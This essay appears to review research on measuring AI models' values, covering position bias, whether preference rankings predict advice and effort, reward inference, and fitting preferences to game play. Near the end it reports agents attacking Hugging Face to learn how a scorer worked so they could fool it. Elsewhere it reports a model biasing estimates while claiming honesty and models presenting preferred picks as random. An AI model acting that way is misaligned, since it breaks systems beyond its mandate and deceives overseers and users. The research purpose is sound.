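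The low agreement in the last row of the table is therefore weak evidence that models' stated and revealed values conflict. When little data is left, a ranking is mostly noise and won't correlate with anything. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values typically have a correlation within about 0.26 of zero, so mildly negative figures are unsurprising. Llama's 0.2 is also hard to distinguish from no agreement, though its 0.7 is not. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable when so many answers are neutral, and recommend modelling neutrality instead of discarding it.

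They also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas, and told it to follow the ranking strictly. This did not reliably bring the rankings closer together, and for the Claude models it consistently moved them further apart.

### When a model always answers "A"

A model without a neutral option might express neutrality by defaulting to one answer letter. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often answered "A" to close questions whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Critics see a habit of picking a letter or position, which in some cases is strong enough to override any preference the model has. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work that found a bias towards "A" across 43 models, and describes a continuing dispute over whether the letter or the position causes such effects.

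Mazeika and colleagues argue that choosing the same letter after the two options are swapped is a model's way of expressing indifference between them. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When the amount was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car. They also found that averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices in many models.

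This evidence shows that the letter doesn't decide every answer, but a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same results, because it would change close choices and leave lopsided ones alone. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position bias concentrated where two options were close in utility, which fits both explanations. The small-improvement test would be more informative. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,900 and at $3,100, it would have either a preference gap or a bias towards "A" strong enough to hide a small preference.

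Averaging makes quite different models look alike:

| | Picks X when X is option A | Picks X when X is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers X, with a strong habit of answering "A" | 97% | 8% | 52% |

The model in the last row has a logistic utility gap of 0.5 in favour of X and a push of 3 towards "A". Without the push, it would pick X 62% of the time. Averaging its choices over the two orders gives 52%, which implies a gap of only about 0.09, so averaging removes most of the preference along with the bias. A researcher who keeps the two orders separate can recover the preference by averaging the log-odds of picking X, which are 3.5 in one order and −2.5 in the other, to get 0.5. This no longer works if the model always answers "A".

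In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (July 2026), Won, Jang and Kim measured how often this happens. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 20 answers per dilemma with the options in each order. Their firmness index ran from 0, for an even split on every dilemma, to 1, for always choosing the same option. They also counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. A model that chose letters at random would appear locked on about six of the 18.

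DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.06 for firmness and was locked on all 18 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and was locked on 11, but its firmness on the other seven was 0.62. On one of the locked dilemmas, it answered "B" all 40 times, which averaging turned into exactly 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, a number Won and colleagues do not consider clearly above chance.

They then changed how they gave these models the same dilemmas. When they switched Opus from Anthropic's command-line client to direct access, its share of locked dilemmas fell from 61% to 39% and its firmness rose to 0.66. With reasoning enabled, Opus's locked share fell to 22%, while its firmness stayed at 0.64. DeepSeek's firmness rose from 0.06 to 0.63 with reasoning enabled, and its locked share fell to 22%.

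If the repeated letters had expressed a settled indifference, firm choices should not have appeared so easily. However, reasoning might create a preference, and Won and colleagues don't claim that any of the readings is the true one. Reasoning also can't explain everything, since most of Opus's increase in firmness came from changing the client with reasoning off both times. Even at maximum effort, Opus reasoned before only 18% of its answers. The system prompt is one likely influence, because adding one typical of AI agents shifted Opus's choice probabilities by an average of 17 percentage points.

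### What a better questionnaire would record

The simplest improvement is to keep the results for each order separate and publish the share of locked pairs beside the utilities, as Won and colleagues recommend. That share should be compared with the share expected from coin tosses. The record should also include the client, system prompt, language and reasoning setting, because each can change the answers.

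Researchers should offer "equal", "it depends" and a refusal as separate answers, because they mean different things and can be merged later. They should also vary the position of the neutral options. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% when it came second or third. These averages barely differ, but the change in position alone made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions.

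Keeping the full text of each reply helps researchers catch choices the model never made. In Won and colleagues' trials, Opus refused to pick a letter about 10% of the time when accessed directly. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, but the software initially extracted an "A" or "B" from them, so the dilemma looked locked when the model had mostly declined to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each unreadable reply as half a vote for each option, which avoids inventing a preference but makes a refusal look like a tie.

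A neutral answer should also be followed up with the small-improvement test. For the exchange rate, researchers would offer GPT-4o one Japanese life against one, two, five, ten and twenty American lives, allow neutral answers, and state what happens to the other group. If GPT-4o picks two Americans over one Japanese person, the rate of ten is wrong for that question, however well the curve fits. If it picks one Japanese person over five Americans, whichever option comes first, that directly supports the claim of unequal value without relying on the curve.

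## Do a model's ranked answers predict what it does?

A fitted utility function could predict nearly every answer a model gives on a questionnaire yet predict nothing else about its behaviour. To count as an objective, the function has to predict what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Suppose a model ranks saving giant pandas far above saving cockroaches. If the ranking describes an objective, the model should tend to recommend panda charities when a user asks where to donate, work harder when good work would save pandas, and give something up to save them.

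So far the rankings predict advice very well. In the most direct test of effort, they predicted nothing that the researchers could detect.

### Advice and other answers

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. They counted how often the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. This share rose with capability and passed 60% for the largest models. A random choice among ten paintings would match 10% of the time, so the utilities have some power to predict the answers. But a model that always names the most famous painting would also score well, because it would probably favour that painting in pairwise comparisons too.

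Advice matters more, because a user may act on it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 potential donation recipients in pairs. In separate conversations, they asked the same models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the two tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with the preference ranking at 0.80 to 0.91.

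The two questions are closely related, so strong agreement isn't very surprising. To reduce refusals, the pairwise prompt also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have led them to use their own preferences. The $100,000 test compares only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the spacing of the utilities predicts the amounts.

The rankings also predicted refusals, which the preference questions hadn't asked about. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a recommendation, and all five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). This may reflect a preference, or controversial recipients may both rank low and trigger refusals learned in training.

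*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random, so the model's preferences should not have affected the choice. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could use to randomise. They mostly presented the picks as random.

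### Working for a preferred reward

Effort is harder to measure. Slama and colleagues gave five models yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ test and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred. One of them scored 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its favourites, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Another model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no clear relationship.

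They found no effect on two sets of longer tasks, one of web research and one of hacking challenges. But these tests couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. Each model made 1,325 attempts at the research tasks for its five favourite recipients and as many for its five least favourite. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups could be as large as 1.9 percentage points for the research tasks and about 3.5 points for the hacking tasks.

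Models may also be doing all they can on such tests already, in which case a preferred reward couldn't raise their scores. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about work by Zhou and Ackerman, reports that urging models to do their absolute best didn't improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Zhou and Ackerman therefore chose tasks on which models do respond to encouragement, namely persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese.

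*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models first made forced choices within four groups of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving animals, saving people from different countries, and enacting US policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a Thurstone model to each group of choices. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and never less than 88.9%, so by this standard the models had coherent preferences.

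Next, each model entered a writing competition. The prompt said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told about the rewards, then judged which text was better. They compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

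Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 of these comparisons, of which 3,865 had a winner. They used similar contests to test other changes to the prompt:

| How often the first text won, leaving out ties | All tasks | Essays | Grants | Incidents | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Told to try hard against not told | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
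| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful reward against no reward | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is compatible with no effect. Similarly, incident reports were 66 words longer when the model was told to try hard, but less than two words longer when it was offered a preferred reward.

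### What does the null result exclude?

The interval excludes a large average effect. Its top is 3.6 points above an even split, while the instruction to try hard moved the win rate by 26.8 points. Swapping a low-ranked reward for a high-ranked one therefore had at most about 13% as much effect on the win rate as telling the model to try. Yet the two rewards were 2.18 apart on the fitted scale, on average. With a noise variance of 1 for each outcome, a model would choose the higher-ranked of two outcomes that far apart about 94% of the time.

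The experiment also makes several explanations for the utilities' failure to predict the models' behavior less plausible. The judges could detect better writing, and the models could produce it. Bigger gaps in utility didn't reliably lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

The data look different for the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, where the text written for the preferred reward won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this entirely to the policies, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked rather than better for policies they liked.

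A small effect, such as one the size of the BoolQ result, remains possible, as does a moderate effect in a single model. Each combination of model and task had about 138 comparisons with a winner, and Zhou and Ackerman widened the intervals because they were testing 28 combinations. By a rough calculation, a combination therefore needed a win rate of about 63% to count as positive. The study also left out the newest frontier models because of the cost.

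### Is a hypothetical reward a fair test?

A commenter on the post objects that the models could probably tell the sponsor was fake. The reply is that harmful rewards changed the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief much more often than suspicion. If disbelief does explain the essay results, it also undermines the exchange rates in the fitted utilities, because a model has even less reason to think that answering "A" on a questionnaire will save anyone.

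The harmful rewards are weaker evidence than they look, though. One of them was research into bioweapons targeting ethnic groups. A model might write a worse essay to keep the sponsor from funding this research, or it might write worse because the prompt contains an alarming phrase. Researchers could test this by reversing the reward, so that the sponsor would cancel the bioweapons research if the essay won. A model acting on the consequences should then write better than usual, while one reacting only to the phrase should still write worse.

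A fairer objection is that good work doesn't always depend on what the worker wants. A doctor may like some patients more than others and still treat them all equally well. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful might suppress preferences in this way, and the essay prompt also encouraged this by telling models to focus solely on the topic. On this view, preferences should affect the work when the task leaves more room for judgement.

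Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind. In their experiment, a user asks for an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all the giraffes in the world, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a certain threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In other prompts, an estimate below the threshold helps the good cause. Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising its assumptions until the estimate fell to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

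The donation was as hypothetical as the essay prize, so hypothetical rewards can affect behaviour. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. First, a small shift in an estimate was enough to secure the donation, whereas the essay had to be better throughout. Second, the bet set a good cause against a bad one, while most of the essay rewards were good things that the model ranked differently. The second explanation fits an agent that makes only coarse distinctions, like the one with five levels. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the bet with one cause from the top third of a model's own ranking and one from the bottom third, neither of them bad.

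In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which suggests that preferences affect effort. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the effects they found are small, and that a model may act on a value in one setting but not in another.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found by forced choice are not necessarily a safety concern, even when they look misaligned. That seems right for the effort a model puts into writing tasks, but too reassuring for the advice it gives. A model that steers users' donations according to its ranking can do harm whether or not it has anything like a desire.

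### Choices the model has to live with

A model faces no consequences for how it ranks hypothetical outcomes, so some newer experiments make it carry out whatever it picks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models this way and found that they avoided tedious work, chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, and tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

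*Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of choice with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, but lets the model opt out. Opting out has a utility of zero by definition, so a negative utility means the model would rather do nothing than do the task. This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which a ranking of outcomes lacks.

These choices measure a model's preferences among its own activities, so they are good evidence about which tasks it will take on but little evidence about whether it would do anything to save pandas.

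Games allow a closer comparison between a model's answers and its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to a model's questionnaire answers and uses them to predict its moves in games involving money, a partner and the environment. It tests these predictions only on the final round, when the model has no later rounds to plan for, so bad planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model would end up with. Errors about the partner's money and the environment varied with the game and the model.

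We shouldn't expect a general ranking to predict specific behaviour well. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, and that asking people whether they intend to do a specific thing predicts it much better. A question about pandas may be too far removed from a translation task to predict what a model does in it.

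### Training the answers

If developers dislike a model's fitted utilities, they can train the model to give different answers. Mazeika and colleagues tried training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly. Real assemblies bring together randomly selected people to deliberate on a contested question. A larger Llama model played the simulated citizens, using profiles based on US census data that included age, occupation, income and state. Each citizen was randomly assigned to be a Democrat or a Republican.

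The researchers drew up 12,746 forced-choice questions about 373 outcomes, and six simulated citizens voted on each. If a share p of them chose option A, the training minimised

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

which is lowest when the model answers "A" with probability p. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activations on a large collection of ordinary instructions, so that it would keep its general abilities.

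After training on 80% of the questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of the rest, up from 73.2%. Its ranking of US policies also became less politically one-sided.

The assembly's vote is itself an unreliable target. If 60% of all possible citizens would choose A, six random votes give A a majority only 54% of the time and give B a majority 18% of the time. The simulated citizens also voted without deliberating, which removes much of the reason for having an assembly, and real people might well have voted differently.

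Even with a perfect assembly, the training would reward only the letter the model gives in answer to a preference question. In another case of Goodhart's law, a model could earn that reward by recognising the questionnaire and answering as the assembly would, while giving the same advice as before everywhere else. The second term favours this solution, because it penalises the model for processing ordinary requests differently.

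The results can't rule this out. The test questions were new, but each outcome in them had appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The ranking of policies also came from forced choices. The closest thing to a test of conduct was a repeat of the open questions, like the one about the museum fire. The share of free answers that matched the outcome with the model's highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this match as mostly preserved. But the score compares the model's answers with its own fitted utilities, so it doesn't show whether the free answers moved towards the assembly's choices.

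### A test of whether conduct changed

A better test would start with behaviour that the original ranking already predicts, such as donation advice. The essay competition would be a poor choice because the ranking had no detectable effect there that training could redirect.

The researchers would pick outcomes that the original model and the assembly rank in opposite orders, and leave some of them out of the training. They would then ask both the original and the trained model for advice in ordinary conversations that don't resemble the questionnaire. They would also need a control model trained the same way but with the assembly's votes shuffled between questions, since any further training can change a model's advice.

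Training reduced the model's disagreement with the assembly from 26.8% of the questionnaire's questions to 9.4%, a drop of about 65%. If disagreement in the model's advice fell by a similar share, and the control model showed no such change, that would be good evidence that the change in answers had carried over to behavior. If the advice did not change, the model would have learned only to answer the questionnaire differently.

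## Can an AI system's objective be read from its actions instead?

Watching what a model does avoids relying on its answers, which predict its conduct unevenly, but its actions are harder to interpret. When an agent says which of two outcomes it prefers, its answer depends mostly on how it values them and how we ask the question. Its actions also depend on what it believes will happen, what it can do and how well it plans.

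*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice can call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the pot. Her cards beat every hand Bob could hold except a very unlikely one, but he has been betting as though he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These aims are opposites, but they lead to the same action because Alice's beliefs also differ. If we asked her whether she would rather win or lose the hand, her honest answer would not depend on her beliefs about the cards, though she might lie.

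### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function, and the system searches for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher observes the policy, knows what each action leads to, and looks for a reward function that would make the policy a good one.

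Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. If every situation earns a reward of zero, all policies earn the same total, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that cares about nothing. Any other constant reward has the same effect, as long as the agent can't change how long the task lasts. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, but the preference for wide margins is an assumption the researcher adds to the behavioural evidence.

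Many later methods assume the agent is noisily rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options. The agent makes each choice with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where a larger β again means more consistent choices.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes aren't. Suppose someone wants to go running every morning but oversleeps six days out of seven. With β set to 1, the formula assigns staying in bed a utility ln 6, or about 1.8, higher than running. Another year of observing the same behavior would make us more confident in this wrong answer.

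### The agent that always goes left

To allow for such mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. We see only the behaviour. Suppose an agent comes to one fork after another and always goes left:

| | Reward for left | Reward for right | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants left and plans well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
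| Wants right and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Wants nothing and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards |

Each row predicts every turn the agent makes, so watching the agent at more forks won't tell us which row is right. The same construction works for any behaviour. We give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, then flip the signs or replace the planner with a habit. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

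This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because carrying it left when it wanted to go right is the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem showing that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the helper's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one. At the fork, deciding by coin toss is exactly half as bad as the worst choice.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose

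Perverse planning sounds far-fetched, and scientists normally prefer simpler hypotheses to far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function.

This doesn't exclude perverse planning. We can take any program in which an agent plans well for some reward, negate the reward, and have the planner negate it again. The two negations cancel, so the agent behaves the same way, and adding them makes the program hardly any longer.

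For people, simplicity favours the wrong explanations. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. All three explanations in the table come close to this limit, because each consists of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. A believable explanation of a person has to include more, because it must identify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Someone who locks herself out of her house, for example, presumably didn't want to. Irrelevant numbers can also affect what people will pay for things, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

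Even a full record of her behaviour wouldn't supply this information, since people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about choices between Allais's lotteries. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program, so a hundred extra bits would make the believable explanation about 10³⁰ times less likely than the habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in their argument. Nobody has formally defined a believable explanation, so they can only conjecture that it is more complex. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest. They assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short.

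All three explanations predict the same turns, so the difference between them might not matter to someone who only wants to predict the agent and already knows what it would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. We don't know this about real AI systems, and developers keep changing them. If the agent wanted to go right but planned badly, an update that improves its planning will suddenly make it start going right.

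### Three ways to narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, which concern what the agent probably wants or what counts as sensible planning. Assuming that the agent isn't perverse removes the second row of the table. Observation alone can't justify such assumptions, but people must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes.

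Choosing the right assumptions is difficult. A researcher could give the model a list of known human biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that the list may omit important ones, and the model could then treat a bias as a preference. Another proposal is to have the model learn the biases along with the preferences. The same researchers reply that the model is not guaranteed to learn the right biases without some constraint on the kinds of mistakes people make.

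Observing the agent in varied environments also helps. Suppose there was cheese down the left-hand path and we move it to the right. If the agent now goes right, it doesn't simply have a habit of going left. It could still have a habit of going wherever the cheese is, or it could hate cheese and choose the actions that serve its goals worst. But if we assume the agent plans perfectly, then according to Armstrong and Mindermann, seeing its best behaviour under all possible rules about what each action leads to would determine its reward except for the zero point and the unit.

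The remaining option is to look inside the agent. If Alice were a computer program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below one half. The first program's objective is to make money, and the second's is for Bob to win. But this method works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. The variables in a neural network don't come with labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents before they can read an objective from the network.

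### What each kind of data can identify

Even if we know how an agent plans, its behaviour leaves some features of its reward function open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which features would stay open with unlimited data. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function R into observations, and the intended use of the reward as another function g, for example one that returns the best policy. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if

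f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

because then every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

One change that optimal behaviour never reveals is potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for every step to

old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount applied to each later step. Suppose a robot goes from a door through a hall to its charger, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for the hall and 0 elsewhere:

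| | Door to hall | Hall to charger | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Shaped reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

The shaped reward gives the robot 4.5 for entering the hall, as though it liked the hall for its own sake. Going back to the door gives −5, so a trip into the hall and out again is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The robot therefore behaves the same way under both rewards, and we can't tell from its behaviour whether it values the hall for itself or only as a way to reach the charger.

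Behaviour in a single environment also depends only on the average reward for each action. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that is clear half the time. The shortcut could be worth 10 when clear and 0 when blocked, or 5 either way. If another route is always worth 7, the robot avoids the shortcut under either reward. Now suppose somebody repairs the shortcut so that it is clear 90% of the time. Its average value rises to 9 under the first reward but stays at 5 under the second, so only a robot with the first reward will start using it. Someone who had watched the robot only before the repair could not tell which reward it had, and so could wrongly predict what it would do afterwards.

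Asking the robot to compare whole trips would have revealed this difference without any repairs, since only the first reward makes a clear shortcut better than a blocked one. The definitions imply the following pattern:

| Change to the reward | Best behaviour in one environment | Best behaviour in many environments | Comparisons of complete trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden unless we know the noise |
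| Move reward between results of the same action | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden if the trips start in the same place |

Comparing unfinished trips can reveal the shaping. A robot with the shaped reward would prefer stopping in the hall (4.5) to staying at the door (0), while one with the original reward would be indifferent. Skalse and colleagues also prove that no calculation on the data can restore a distinction the data don't contain, so a researcher has to choose the right kind of data at the start.

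### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, tries to jointly estimate language models' preferences and how imperfectly the models act on them. Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one game, players could give tokens to a shared fund. In another, they had to give enough between them to avoid the risk of a loss, and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. The prompt stated the partner's rule, so that a model's wrong guesses about the partner were less likely to be mistaken for preferences.

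Apart from a fixed scale, the utility function is

U = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between the two) + v × environment,

where m, v and the size of q add up to 1. Here a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner's money, and a negative q means that the model likes inequality. Five further numbers describe the model's decisions: how reliably it picks better options, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random.

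A simple case shows why the researchers estimate all of these together. Suppose each token given to the fund returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies whatever the model gave in the previous round. Giving a token costs the model 0.4 now but brings in 0.8 in the next round, if there is one:

| | First of two rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only its own money and plans ahead | Gives | Keeps |
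| Wants only its own money and looks one round ahead | Keeps | Keeps |
| Values both players' money equally | Gives | Gives |

Someone who saw only the first round could mistake foresight for generosity. To help separate such explanations, the researchers used 500 scenarios per game, varying the partners, payoffs and number of rounds.

To check the estimates, they also instructed the models to adopt particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Across 23 sets of priorities, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. The method recovered broad priorities better than exact weights. When the instructions implied a weight on money of one third or one half, the average estimates were nearly identical, at 0.47 and 0.48. Models told to care only about the environment got an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the game about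 avoiding a loss, but only 0.42 in the game about the shared resource. Either the models followed their instructions less closely in that game or their choices were weaker evidence of their priorities.

The researchers also checked the joint model by predicting choices in scenarios left out of the fitting. It generally did better than a model that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. It also did better than a model that took the instructed priorities as given and fitted only the mistakes, which suggests that some of the departures from the instructions were real. The researchers then used the numbers fitted in one game to predict actions in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as assuming that the AI system followed its instructions perfectly.

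When the models had no instructions, their play suggested they put almost no weight on the partner's money, while their questionnaire answers implied they cared about both players' money about equally. This difference would help explain why predictions based on the questionnaires were wrong about how much money the models would end up with.

None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. The fit assumes that the model is never more likely to pick an option because it is worse, and doesn't allow negative weights on money or the environment. Those restrictions exclude a perverse planner before the researchers look at any data. They seem reasonable, but they are normative assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

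### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks when about 700 of them went outside those tasks and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. An observer might reasonably have guessed instead that they were trying to steal the answers.

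The attack fits either motive, but the agents' beliefs support METR's explanation. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't included that check, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. Someone who knew the real rules but not what the agents believed about them would have struggled to explain the attack.

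METR learned about these beliefs from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and from about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. The reasoning is closer to evidence from inside the system than the actions are, though it may not reflect everything that drives a model's choices. The agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts. However, they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which makes it more credible than if they had expected the scorer to read it. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

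The finding explains what the agents were trying to do, but not why they cared about fooling the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which seems to count against each agent wanting only the best score for itself. But other agents sometimes recruited these agents by arguing that they had no score left to lose. An agent that believed this could have helped the group without lowering its own score.

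METR couldn't run the main model involved, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models in such cases and analyse their training data. With that access, investigators could repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment and convince the agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. METR's account of their motive would gain support if the agents then stopped investigating the scorer, but if they carried on, concern about the check could not be the whole explanation.
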